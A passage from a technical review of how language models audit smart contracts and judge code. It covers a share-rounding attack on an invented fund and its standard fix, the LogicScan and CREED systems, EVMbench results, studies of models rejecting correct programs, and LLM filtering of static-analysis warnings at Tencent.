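    uint256 bought = amount * totalShares / held;
    token.transferFrom(msg.sender, address(this), amount);
    shares[msg.sender] += bought;
    totalShares += bought;
}
```

The division drops the remainder, as it did in the instalment shop. Suppose an attacker is the first customer and buys one share for one unit of money. The attacker then sends 10,000 units straight to the fund's address without calling `deposit`. The fund now holds 10,001 units and has one share outstanding.

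The next customer deposits 15,000 units. The deposit should buy about one and a half shares, but the program computes floor(15,000 × 1 / 10,001) = 1. The fund now holds 25,001 units for two shares, so each share is worth 12,500. The customer has lost 2,500 units and the attacker has gained almost as much. A deposit of 10,000 would have bought no shares, because the result would have been rounded down to zero.

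Every line runs as written, but the code breaks the rule that a deposit must buy its fair share of the fund. This rule is a domain constraint that appears nowhere in the code. Whole-number division nearly always loses a small amount, so a rule that demanded exact fairness would reject every fund. Whoever writes the rule has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

The standard safeguard is to calculate as if the fund had some extra shares and an extra unit of money that belong to nobody:

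```solidity
bought = amount * (totalShares + 1000) / (held + 1);
```

The attacker now gets 1,000 shares for the first unit, and the customer's 15,000 units buy 2,999 shares worth 14,999 units. The attacker can recover only about 5,001 of the 10,001 units spent, so the attack is no longer profitable.

Rounding up instead would be worse. *Knowledge Over Parameters* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real contract that gave depositors an extra share whenever the division left a remainder. In the invented fund, with one share and 10,001 units, a deposit of one unit would then buy a share worth 5,001 units. The small model GPT-5-nano missed the flaw in the real contract when it followed a checklist that another model had written, because the list covered only general mistakes such as dividing before multiplying. It also missed the flaw with a correct checklist, because it skipped some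 of the steps.

### Taking the rules from established contracts

LogicScan, published in February 2026, looks for the missing rules in other people's contracts. Its main example is Euler, which let customers borrow money against a deposit and donate part of that deposit to its reserves. The donation function checked that customers had enough to donate, but not that the remainder still covered their debts. In March 2023, an attacker used donations to push an account into forced liquidation and then bought its assets cheaply. Euler lost about $197 million.

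Another lending contract, PoolInstance, includes the missing check in its withdrawal function. A withdrawal and a donation have different purposes, but both reduce the deposit that secures a loan. LogicScan is designed to detect checks that established contracts include but the contract under review omits.

It starts with 817,772 Ethereum contracts and keeps 43,749 that have been in use for a long time and handle many transactions. It sorts them by words in their names, such as "Pool" or "Vault". For each public function, a small model, gpt-oss-20b, writes a one-sentence description and lists the checks that the function makes before it acts. The model then translates the checks into a simple specification language. Euler's donation and PoolInstance's withdrawal would look roughly like this:

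```
order(check[balance_ge_amount], burn)
order(check[balance_ge_amount, health_ge_threshold], burn)
```

The brackets contain the conditions, and the last word is the action. "Health" measures the deposit against the debt. An ordinary program checks the translation's grammar and whether it has as many conditions as the source code has checks. If either test fails, the model gets up to four attempts to repair the translation. A translation with incorrect conditions would still pass if it had the right number of them and followed the grammar.

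Different contracts express the same condition in different words, such as `only_owner` and `caller_is_owner`, so the researchers built a dictionary of synonyms, partly by hand, from the 2,000 most common of more than 62,000 conditions.

To judge a new function, LogicScan finds up to five functions with similar descriptions in the same category of contract. A stronger model, such as GPT-5, summarises the rules they share, checks whether the new function enforces them, and assesses whether any difference is harmless. The model also receives the other functions that change the same variables, in case one of them contains a check missing from the new function.

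The five examples can contain different conditions, so LogicScan keeps only those that appear in at least three and drops the rest as specific to one project. The model then rechecks its answer against the remaining conditions. For Euler, this works only if a search on the donation function returns withdrawal functions and most of them check the customer's debt.

The specification language would help little with the invented fund, because it records checks but not arithmetic, and the safeguard against unfair rounding is a change to a formula. Gao, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that LogicScan misses subtle arithmetic bugs, such as the one in Balancer v2, where an attacker accumulated tiny rounding errors over many operations.

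### LogicScan's results

The researchers tested LogicScan on two sets of flawed contracts. DeFiHacks contains contracts that attackers had exploited, and Web3Bugs contains projects whose flaws human auditors had reported. They also tested it on up to 200 of the most valuable contracts, which they assumed to be free of logic flaws. They compared LogicScan with GPT-5.2 working alone, two conventional analysers, and GPTScan, which combines static analysis with the older model GPT-3.5.

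| Judge | Flaws found, DeFiHacks (of 70) | False alarms, DeFiHacks | Flaws found, Web3Bugs (of 134) | False alarms, Web3Bugs | False alarms, valuable contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicScan | 66 | 19 | 111 | 56 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 43 | 192 | 52 | 231 | 40 |
| GPTScan | 16 | 14 | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| ZepScope | 4 | 217 | 1 | 263 | 48 |
| Slither | 1 | 285 | 0 | 341 | 53 |

LogicScan's advertised F1 score of 85.2% is for DeFiHacks alone. Across both sets of flawed contracts, its F1 score is 77.7%, with 86.8% recall and 70.2% precision. Including the 18 false alarms on valuable contracts, which these overall figures omit, lowers the precision to about 66%, still far higher than that of GPT-5.2 alone.

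A version that only compared each function with the retrieved examples had a false alarm rate of 47% on DeFiHacks and 53% on Web3Bugs. Adding the functions that change the same variables lowered the rates to 21.3% and 38.3%, and adding the vote lowered them further to 12.8% and 29%. The researchers do not report how many real flaws each version found, so the vote may also have removed some correct rules.

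The denominator of these rates is also unclear. On the valuable contracts, 18 false alarms gave a rate of 7.1%, which implies about 250 sound functions. Even a simple token contract usually has about ten public functions, so 200 contracts should have far more than that.

### When a product departs from common practice

About half of LogicScan's false alarms on the flawed sets (38 of 75) were on functions that differed from common practice for legitimate reasons. For example, it reported a missing check in a digital collectibles contract that let owners appoint themselves as the operator of their own items. Most similar contracts forbid this, but the technical standard allows it and it does no harm.

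OpenZeppelin's widely used contract library once had this check too and later dropped it. Many contracts copy such libraries, so three out of five contracts may agree only because their teams copied the same old decision. If established contracts share a mistake, the majority vote can turn it into a rule.

A new product may also need a rule that no older product had. If that rule is missing, LogicScan's comparison won't detect it. Other differences are deliberate, such as when a fund with an entry fee gives depositors less than their fair share. Only someone who knows about the fee can tell this from a rounding error. LogicScan flags differences for human review, which is sensible, but reviewers would spend much of their time on intended ones.

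Some false alarms did not involve unusual designs. In 13 cases the function's caller had already made the check, a cross-module dependency of the kind that caused problems in the vulnerability tests. In seven, the Solidity language itself provided the protection. For example, it cancels a withdrawal that would make a balance negative, so the contract needs no explicit check.

### Inferring what the developer assumed

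In October 2026, Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, took the rules from the function under review instead. Their system, CREED, is for software in general. A single prompt tells the model to work through these steps:

1. Identify what the function does, both as a whole and in its individual operations.
2. Infer what the developer must have believed for each action to be safe.
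3. Judge whether each belief is reasonable by the standards of good security practice.
4. Work out the conditions under which the belief would be false.
5. Report the resulting vulnerabilities, with their causes and conditions.

A function in the content-management system PublicCMS cancelled a payment after checking that the payment belonged to the right site. CREED inferred the belief that belonging to the same site was sufficient permission, and judged it unreasonable because one user could then cancel another's payment.

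In the second example, the belief was reasonable but did not hold in the code. PolarLearn's login function returned the same error for an unknown user and for a wrong password, which should hide whether an account exists. However, it ran a slow password calculation only for existing users, so an attacker could discover accounts by measuring the response time.

Liu and Böhme tested CREED with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 functions with recently disclosed vulnerabilities. CREED found and correctly explained 39, compared with 34 for the same model with thinking mode on and a plainer prompt. The gap is only five functions, so chance may account for some of it. In the paired test, CREED reported the flaw in the faulty version and not in the repaired one for 33 pairs, compared with 26 for the plainer prompt.

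CREED can't confirm that a developer held a belief. The third step compares the belief with general practice, and the fourth produces conditions that someone still has to check against the rest of the program. For example, if CREED wrongly infers that a function expects validated input, the report might describe a danger that the function already handles.

Liu and Böhme checked the first finding for each function by hand, and 37 of the 50 were real, including 23 that were the known flaw and 14 that were other vulnerabilities. In ten of the 13 false alarms, CREED had worked out the dangerous condition correctly, but a caller or another function prevented it. These ten mistakes were about the surrounding code more than the developer's beliefs. The precision of CREED's other 260 findings is unknown.

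When Liu and Böhme filtered CREED's findings automatically by having other agents debate them, the number of findings per known flaw fell from 7.9 to 2.8, but the number of known flaws found also fell, from 39 to 18.

Each step seems to help. CREED found 30 flaws without the first step and 33 without either the third or the fourth. It still failed when the rule was specific to one application. In one such case, a user without permission to download a file could share it. The application's policy forbade this, but general security practice does not, and the policy was not evident from the function.

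In principle, this approach suits the invented fund better than LogicScan's does. A model could infer from the division that shares are meant to be proportional to deposits, then look for deposits where they are not. It would also have to recognise that anyone can raise the fund's balance by sending it money.

### Frontier models as contract auditors

EVMbench is the main public test of how well models audit smart contracts. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm presented it in February 2026 in *Introducing EVMbench*. It covers 120 serious flaws from 40 audits. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest detection score when the test appeared, 45.6%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

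By September the best unaided result was much higher. Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, ran newer models on the same test, first alone and then with access to 83 written audit guides:

| Model | Flaws found alone (of 120) | Flaws found with guides available | Audits in which it opened a guide (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79 | 97 | 40 |
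| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 | 50 | 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36 | 41 | 3 |

Claude never opened a guide, so its two extra finds are only run-to-run variation, and GPT-5.5's gain of 18 is much larger. Like Mason's kernel prompts, the guides seem to supply knowledge that a capable model can use if it opens them. The guides also cover common programming flaws much better than the rules of particular financial products.

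Only 29% of GPT-5.5's unaided reports matched a known flaw. The true precision may be higher, because EVMbench gives no credit for a real flaw that the original auditors missed.

OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the flaws rated as highly severe in the answer key could not be exploited in practice. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, point out that the audit material was public before any of the tested models were released, so the models may have seen the answers in training.

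Results by type of flaw suggest that unaided models were still weak on rounding in mid-2026. In Sun and colleagues' test, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found 64% of the flaws that let an attacker manipulate a price, with no false alarms. It found none of the precision errors, a group that includes unfair share rounding, and Codex with GPT-5.5 found one. This is weak evidence because, judging by the percentages, the test included only six precision errors.

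Sun and colleagues' system, EvoVuln, found four of the six with the much smaller GPT-5-nano. It turns a detection rule into a short program that asks the model yes-or-no questions about the code, so the model cannot skip a step. A stronger model first revised the rule using five flawed and five sound contracts. Without the program, GPT-5-nano found none. EvoVuln still raised about six false alarms on precision errors.

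*AI Smart Contract Audit* (Mansouri, November 27, 2026) reports the newest results. The security firm Dedaub had models repeat eight of its past audits without seeing the reports. The six audits of Solidity code contained 22 serious bugs. A flagship model (Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra) given a single prompt found 45% of them, up from 23% in June. The best system built specially for auditing found 60%.

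Across all eight audits, the agents together found 17 of the 22 critical and high-severity bugs, but only 15 of the 39 medium ones. Mansouri writes that the medium bugs the agents missed tend to involve business logic, accounting and the product's specification, but gives no counts. Dedaub sells human audits, and it ran each agent only once. But it also reports results unfavorable to its auditors, including 16 serious bugs that they missed and the agents found.

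Unaided models therefore find some violations of business rules but miss many. A frontier model may well recognise the share-rounding attack by now, because public write-ups describe it in detail. That knowledge would not help it judge a rule that only one product has.

Mansouri concludes that models are already useful for finding some serious bug somewhere, but cannot yet be trusted to confirm that a particular contract is ready to use. Xiao, Killian and colleagues had already reported in December 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found two previously unknown flaws in 2,849 recently deployed contracts. As with the PHP flaws, finding these did not show that the rest of the code was sound.

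Cheap audits may still be worthwhile for code that no one has audited. *Wake 5* cites a study of attacks in the first half of 2026, including 68 on projects with a known audit history. In those 68 attacks, 94% of the reported losses came through routes that no identified audit had covered. Some of these routes may not have involved contract code. For those that did, checking the code with a single prompt to a flagship model would have cost about $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines at Dedaub's prices.

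## Rejecting correct code when nothing is missing

Models reject a lot of correct code even in short programming exercises, where the requirement is written down and the model sees the whole self-contained function. In the earlier cases, a wrong verdict could often be explained by information the model lacked, such as a team's habits, a caller in another file or a lender's rules. These exercises largely rule out that explanation.

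In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on three standard collections of Python problems. HumanEval has 164 hand-written tasks, MBPP has several hundred short ones, and QuixBugs is a small set of algorithms with known defects. The models saw only correct solutions, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%. When asked only whether the code met the requirement, they rejected between 20% and 48% of the solutions.

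The follow-up study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), adds a faulty version of each program. Jin and Chen call false alarms "false negatives" and missed defects "false positives".

### Three ways of asking

Five models judged every program with three prompts. The direct prompt asked only for a yes or no. The second also asked for a short explanation after the verdict. The full prompt asked for a verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a repaired version. The table compares the direct prompt with the full one:

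| Model | False alarms, HumanEval | Missed defects, HumanEval | False alarms, MBPP | Missed defects, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% → 73% | 2% → 0% | 36% → 88% | 4% → about 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% → 34% | 9% → 5% | 35% → 40% | 10% → 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% → 36% | 2% → 1% | 59% → 62% | 7% → 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% → 84% | 17% → 6% | 75% → 88% | 4% → 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% → 49% | 7% → 5% | 61% → 74% | 5% → 4% |

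False alarms also rose for all five models on QuixBugs. On MBPP, the full prompt removed nearly all of GPT-4o's 19 missed defects but added 267 false alarms.

GPT-4o could tell the correct and incorrect versions of most of these programs apart. With the direct prompt, it must have judged both versions correctly in at least 60% of the MBPP pairs. With the full prompt, it accepted only 12% of the correct programs, so it could have judged both versions correctly in at most 12% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

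The exact percentages are less certain than the direction. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o rejected 48% of correct HumanEval solutions in the first study and 26% in the second. The second study used a different edition of HumanEval, and GPT-4o itself may have changed between the studies.

### Why asking for a repair leads to rejections

Asking for an explanation alone raised false alarms in eight of the 15 combinations of model and collection, lowered them in six and left them unchanged in one. Adding the request for a repair then increased them on all three collections for every model except Llama.

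Jin and Chen argue that a model that has to justify and patch code starts to assume there is something to patch. The order of the steps in the full prompt supports a version of this. The prompt asks for the verdict first, and both later steps begin "If your answer was NO". A model writes its answer in order, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot improve it. The instructions can still influence the verdict, and since most of them concern what to do about faulty code, they might make the model more likely to judge the code faulty.

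GPT-4o's contradictions fit this account. Its explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of those, it answered no and then argued that the code was fine. These cases are few compared with the roughly 1,000 times it rejected a correct program when given these two prompts.

When the models rejected correct code, they mostly objected to what it did and rarely to its style or speed. In 48% of 4,190 explanations, they claimed an error in the logic, often without giving an input that would make the code fail. Another 14% relied on an unstated requirement, 13% on a supposed mistake at a boundary, such as `<` instead of `<=`, and 12% on a misreading of the task.

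Jin and Chen also report that correct rejections often came with the wrong diagnosis. GPT-4o's explanations matched the recorded bug type in only 58 to 71% of cases. Their own example suggests that this matching criterion is too harsh. A loop stopped at 12 instead of 0, and GPT-4o's explanation identified this error. But it described the problem as "missing" logic, so the study counted a mismatch with the label "value misuse".

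### Two remedies

The 2025 study tried prompts in which the model reasons before it decides. In one, the model describes what the program should do, describes what the code does, and compares the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o's rejection rate for correct HumanEval solutions fell from 48% to 15%, but Gemini's rate on MBPP rose from 34% to 38%. The test also contained no faulty code, so the prompt may simply have made the models more lenient.

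The 2026 study runs the model's proposed repair. When a model rejects a program and supplies a repair, a filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement:

- If both versions pass and behave alike, the repair was unnecessary and the verdict changes to yes.
- If only the original passes, the repair broke something and the verdict also changes to yes.
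- If only the repair passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice.

Averaged over the five models, false alarms with the full prompt fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. Missed defects rose slightly in most cases, by 2.5 percentage points for several models on QuixBugs.

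These numbers are weak evidence about code without tests, because the filter uses the benchmark's own tests. Running those tests without the model should clear nearly every correct solution, yet the filter rejected 16 to 29% of them. Some of GPT-4o's extra tests may have been wrong, or some rejections may have come without a usable repair.

### Choosing between two programs

A judge that tends to reject code cannot reject both programs when it has to pick one of two. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this format for 5,352 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, to tasks based on programming-contest problems. Random guessing would score 50%.

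Models that reason at length before answering did much better than older ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82% and Claude Sonnet 4 80%, compared with 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Jin and Chen's first study used the last two models, so part of what it found may be a weakness of older models. When ten of the reasoning models instead scored each program separately from 1 to 5, both programs got the same score in about half of the pairs.

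One of these pairs shows how a judge can go wrong even when it has all the information it needs. The task is to make all the numbers in a list equal to one palindrome, a number such as 121 that reads the same backwards, in as few steps as possible. Each step changes one number by 1. The correct program sorts the palindromes by distance from the list's median and tries the nearest 1,000. The other program tries every palindrome below a billion.

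Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, report that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the second program. It worried that the best palindrome might not be among the first 1,000. That cannot happen. As the target moves away from the median, it moves away from at least half of the numbers, so the total cost never falls. The best palindrome must be the nearest one on one side of the median or the other. For the list 10, 12, 13, 18, 47, whose median is 13, the costs are:

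| Target | 9 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 55 | 47 | 60 | 93 |

Qwen3-4B had described both programs accurately and identified the second as slow. Its error was to treat a possible problem as a defect without checking it. Models make similar mistakes when weighing evidence from static analysers.

The researchers then showed it the same two programs with a note saying that the first came with "detailed step-by-step reasoning". This time it chose the correct one, although the note contained nothing about palindromes.

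### Notes, comments and order

Zhao and colleagues tried eleven such notes, always attached to the first program. The table gives the accuracy of two small models at choosing between solutions, depending on whether the correct program came first or second:

| Note on the first program | Qwen3-4B, correct first / second | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct first / second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% / 75% | 61% / 44% |
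| A refined revision | 77% / 65% | 87% / 17% |
| Confident tone | 76% / 67% | 93% / 8% |
| Extended, highly detailed | 58% / 80% | 30% / 72% |

Accuracy hardly changes when averaged over the two positions. Qwen2.5-Coder scores 53% without a note and 50% with the note about tone. The notes changed which program the models chose without making them better at identifying the correct one. Qwen3-4B's figures exclude about half of the cases because it never gave a usable verdict on them.

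The audit also reports results for an unnamed GPT model, but these are not usable. Within each task, the GPT model's overall accuracy is higher than Qwen3-4B's by the same amount in every row: 12.48 points for choosing solutions, 8.50 for repairs and 19.03 for tests. Two models tested separately would not produce that pattern, so the audit is evidence about small models only.

Stronger models are also sensitive to how code is presented. In CodeJudgeBench, swapping the order of the two programs changed accuracy by up to 14%, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Removing comments lowered average accuracy only from 70.3% to 69.3%, although Jiang and colleagues describe the effect as significant.

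Comments matter more when they mislead. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added comments to contest programs without changing what the programs did. A comment that misdescribed the task cut GPT-4o's acceptance of correct code by 22 to 27 percentage points in the four languages with detailed results. A human reviewer might also object to such a comment, but the question was whether the program worked. Adding the words "correct code" raised GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs by 5 to 8 points, but it also caught 9 to 12 points fewer of the faulty ones.

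Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging made it less sensitive to the misleading comment. But the share of correct Python programs it accepted when no comment was added fell from 80% to 64%, so writing test cases did more harm than the comment.

### Models that lean the other way

Models sometimes accept faulty code more often than they reject correct code. Moon and colleagues found that, when programs had no added comments, GPT-4o accepted 84 to 90% of correct ones but also 37 to 43% of faulty ones. Their prompt had the model reason before judging, and their faulty programs were real wrong entries from contests, which are probably harder to recognise than the small changes in HumanEval's faulty versions. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) reports a similar tendency in GPT-4.1-mini, which rejected 16% of correct programs and accepted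 23% of faulty ones.

For newer models, the closest comparison is *Delulu* (2026), in which GPT-5.2-Codex judged a valid and an invented way of filling a gap in a real source file. It judged both correctly in 56 to 90% of cases, depending on the kind of error, and did best on undefined variables, which a reader can check immediately. These figures don't separate false alarms from missed defects. Another model wrote the invented versions, and nobody had run them at that stage, so some labels may be wrong. The test also doesn't compare prompts, so it is unclear whether asking for repairs still has such a large effect.

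### Vague requirements and wrong labels

Some of the rejections may have been correct. Suppose a task asks for "the largest number in a list" and the solution crashes on an empty list. A judge that rejects the solution has either invented a requirement or found a real gap, depending on whether one reads the task as covering empty lists.

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) notes that several problems in HumanEval and MBPP have ambiguous descriptions or wrong tests. *MHPP* (2024) traces 10.6% of the model errors it examined on MBPP to unclear descriptions and another 8.2% to missing constraints or incorrect tests. MBPP problems normally come with a few tests that help clarify what the code should do, but Jin and Chen's published prompt includes only the requirement and the code. Passing the tests also doesn't prove that code is correct. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code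 Generation Errors* (2024) found 19 generated solutions that passed every HumanEval test but were still wrong, including one that failed when its input was 0.

If a fifth of the reference solutions deserved rejection on some fair reading, which is a generous assumption, that could explain most of the 26% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected on HumanEval with the direct prompt. On MBPP, where the model rejected 59%, almost 40 percentage points would remain unexplained.

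Vague tasks and wrong labels also cannot explain the difference between prompts, because the programs, requirements and labels stayed the same while GPT-4o's false alarm rate on MBPP rose from 36% to 88%. At most, an ambiguous task gives a model something to report as a fault when it is already looking for one.

Jin and Chen suggest making a judge cite the part of the requirement that the code violates and give an input on which the code fails, but they did not test this. With functions this short, a developer could run the input to check the objection.

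## Sorting static-analysis warnings at Tencent

Sorting a static analyser's warnings is a narrower task than judging a whole program. The analyser has already flagged a line and a suspected bug, so the model only has to decide whether the program can really fail there. Keeping a false alarm wastes some of a developer's time, while dismissing a real bug may mean that nobody looks at that warning again.

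In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 433 warnings about the advertising software of the Chinese technology company Tencent. Most of the code is in C or C++. Tencent's own analyser, BkCheck, scans every change a developer submits. A developer then checks each warning, and a second person rechecks those the developer considers false. Five employees told the researchers that each check takes about 10 minutes, so a warning takes 10 to 20 minutes of work.

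| Type of warning | False alarms | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Null pointer | 107 | 29 |
| Division by zero | 139 | 19 |
| Access outside an array | 82 | 57 |
| Total | 328 | 105 |

These warnings are probably easier to judge than the ones Tencent's developers see every day. The researchers excluded warnings that the reviewers could not settle and those that depended on unavailable code. Missing code is what makes cross-module dependencies hard to judge. False alarms make up 76% of the sample, but more than 90% of warnings when the excluded ones are counted.

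### Prompts and hybrids

The researchers tested four models, all from 2025 or earlier. They started with a basic prompt, then tried asking for step-by-step reasoning, describing the type of bug, or adding examples of real bugs and false alarms.

They also tested two hybrid designs. LLM4SA gives the model the warning together with the surrounding code, including callers and callees, and asks for a verdict. LLM4PFA breaks the question into smaller ones about the conditions under which the program would reach the bug. In each cell, the first figure is the share of false alarms removed and the second is the share of real bugs kept (the recall):

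| Set-up | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3-Coder | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 45% / 66% | 26% / 83% | 52% / 62% | 29% / 84% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40% / 76% | 25% / 94% | 38% / 79% | 24% / 90% |
| Description of the bug type | 52% / 54% | 60% / 87% | 65% / 64% | 57% / 83% |
| Examples | 43% / 64% | 72% / 74% | 72% / 59% | 65% / 83% |
| LLM4SA | 84% / 84% | 89% / 72% | 96% / 65% | 92% / 86% |
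| LLM4PFA | 98% / 75% | 94% / 88% | 98% / 79% | 95% / 86% |

With the basic prompt, the models did little better than chance. GPT-4o removed 45% of the false alarms and kept 66% of the real bugs. Dismissing 45% of the warnings at random would remove the same share of false alarms and keep 55% of the real bugs.

Step-by-step reasoning helped all four models keep more real bugs, although Du and colleagues call it the weakest of the prompting strategies. Claude kept 94% of real bugs, up from 83%, and still removed almost as many false alarms. The strategy looks weak when judged by accuracy because three quarters of the warnings are false, so a model can gain accuracy by dismissing more of them.

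The study's main result is that LLM4PFA removed 94 to 98% of false alarms "while maintaining high recall", which ranged from 75 to 88%. With GPT-4o, it removed 98% of the false alarms but also dismissed about 26 of the 105 real bugs. With Claude, it removed 94% of the false alarms and dismissed about 13 real bugs.

The researchers write that companies expect a recall of at least 90%, so people still have to check some warnings. They suggest letting LLM4PFA replace one of the two rounds of human review. This could work if a person still checked every warning the model dismissed, but the saving would then be much smaller than the 94 to 98% suggests.

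The simpler LLM4SA already achieved much of the improvement over the prompts. With DeepSeek-R1, the two hybrids kept the same share of real bugs, and LLM4PFA removed only three percentage points more of the false alarms. The difference was larger with Claude, where LLM4PFA kept 88% of the real bugs and LLM4SA kept 72%.

### A chain of conditions across three functions

Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis*, designed LLM4PFA for warnings about paths that no run of the program can take. Here is an invented example:

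```c
void show_plan(int id) {
    struct plan *p = find_plan(id);  /* null if there is no such plan */
    int known = (p != NULL);
    quote(p, known);
}

void quote(struct plan *p, int known) {
    int ready = known && rates_loaded();
    print_price(p, ready);
}

void print_price(struct plan *p, int ready) {
    if (!ready)
        return;
    printf("%d payments\n", p->count);
}
```

The pointer `p` can be null in the first function, and the last function reads `p->count`, which would crash the program if `p` were null. An analyser that follows the pointer but ignores the conditions will report a bug. LLM4PFA assumes that `p` is null and goes through the functions in order:

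1. An ordinary program lists the conditions that decide whether execution gets through the function. Any condition around the next call or the suspect line must be true, and any condition that leads to an early return must be false. To reach the last line of `print_price`, `!ready` must be false.
2. The model works out which values the variables in these conditions can have, using what it learned from the earlier functions. If `p` is null, `known` is 0, and so `ready` is 0.
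3. If a condition depends on the result of another function, the model can look up that function's code and go deeper if necessary, for up to five rounds. Here it has no need to look up `rates_loaded`, because `ready` is 0 whatever that function returns.
4. The model translates the conditions and values into a script for Z3, a conventional program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the script fails, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it.
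5. If Z3 finds a contradiction in any of the functions, LLM4PFA dismisses the warning. Otherwise it keeps it.

Put together, the conditions in the example are:

```text
p is null
known = (p is not null)
ready = known and rates_loaded
ready is true
```

The first two lines make `known` false, which makes `ready` false and contradicts the last line. The warning is a false alarm.

Suppose the second function used `||` (or) instead of `&&` (and). If the rates were loaded, `ready` would be true even for a plan that does not exist, and the program would crash. All four conditions could then hold, so LLM4PFA should keep the warning. But if the model misread `||` as "and", Z3 would correctly find a contradiction in the wrong conditions, and LLM4PFA would dismiss a real bug. Z3 can check whether the conditions contradict each other, but not whether they match the code. Designs such as EVIDENT, from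 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), instead leave the final decision to a static analyser.

Real chains are harder to follow because other code separates the links. In one false alarm from the Linux kernel, a function sets two flags only if a pointer is not null. About 70 lines later, it uses the pointer only if both flags are set. CodeQL warned of a crash, although the two conditions together rule one out.

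In the 2025 tests on open-source C programs, LLM4PFA with the small model GPT-4o-mini kept 42 of 45 real bugs and removed 72% of the false alarms about null pointers. In a comparison of variants, the share of false alarms removed fell from 71% to 26% when LLM4PFA did not look up further functions. It fell to 30% when the model had to translate all the conditions at once, because many of the scripts then failed.

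LLM4PFA discarded the warning for one real bug in the kernel because it had extracted the conditions incorrectly. The variant that translated everything at once kept the warning only because its script failed and the default was to keep it.

### Costs and remaining failures

At Tencent, LLM4PFA took between 13 and 58 seconds per warning, depending on the model. The cost per warning ranged from a quarter of a cent with DeepSeek-R1 to 12 cents with Claude. Checking all 433 warnings with Claude would cost about $52, while checking them by hand would take 72 to 144 hours. Du and colleagues also report that the models' explanations cut the time a person needed to check a warning from about 10 minutes to 3.

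Most methods did best on division by zero, where the bugs follow a few simple patterns. They did worst on null pointers, because these bugs vary more and many false alarms depend on complicated conditions like those in the kernel example.

The researchers also examined the warnings that every method misjudged. The functions containing them had on average 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than those in the whole dataset. They had 68 more lines and 19 more conditional statements than even the functions in cases that only LLM4PFA got right. The researchers treat long code and chained conditions as separate weaknesses, but long functions usually contain more conditions, so these averages cannot show which of the two caused the errors.

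The third weakness they describe is a poor understanding of some code, especially code with unusual syntax, pointer manipulation or deeply nested data structures. They suspect that the models were trained on too little of it. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because Tencent's code is confidential and the study shows none of the failed cases. A model may also have misjudged a data structure because it never received the definition.

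Newer evidence suggests that agents can overcome some of these problems. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 50 CodeQL warnings from C and C++ projects, using code from after the model's training. With a plain prompt, the model recognised 8 of the 22 false alarms. As an agent that could search the project and run small calculations, it recognised 21 and wrongly dismissed one of the 28 correct warnings.

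The plain model still recognised only 8 when given the files that the agent had opened. Working through the code in steps therefore seems to have mattered more than having it all at once, which fits LLM4PFA's results.

In a larger test on artificial Java programs, the same agent dismissed a much higher share of real vulnerabilities, 314 of 1,411 (22%). It dismissed under 3% of the flaws that let an attacker inject commands or database queries, but 77% of those involving weak encryption and 85% of those involving weak hashing. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent sometimes mistook such warnings for advice on good practice, or assumed protections that did not exist.

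### How the share of real bugs affects the score

LineVul, one of the older systems in the Tencent study, labelled every warning a false alarm. This made it useless as a filter, but its accuracy was 76% because 76% of the warnings were false alarms. The 16 combinations of model and prompt that didn't use a hybrid design all had an accuracy of 72% or less.

Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested three models on four sets of warnings with very different shares of false alarms. The warnings came from the analysers PMD and SonarQube, which had scanned Java snippets from the programming site Stack Overflow and the web server Apache Tomcat. Many concerned style, such as missing comments, so a "real" warning here is one that correctly reports a broken rule and need not be a bug. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o4-mini, with the last column worked out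 from the published rates:

| Set of warnings | Share of false alarms | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Accuracy of o4-mini | False alarms removed | Real warnings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMD, Stack Overflow | 71% | 71% | 95% | 94% | 98% |
| PMD, Tomcat | 62% | 62% | 63% | 73% | 47% |
| SonarQube, Stack Overflow | 20% | 80% | 88% | 53% | 97% |
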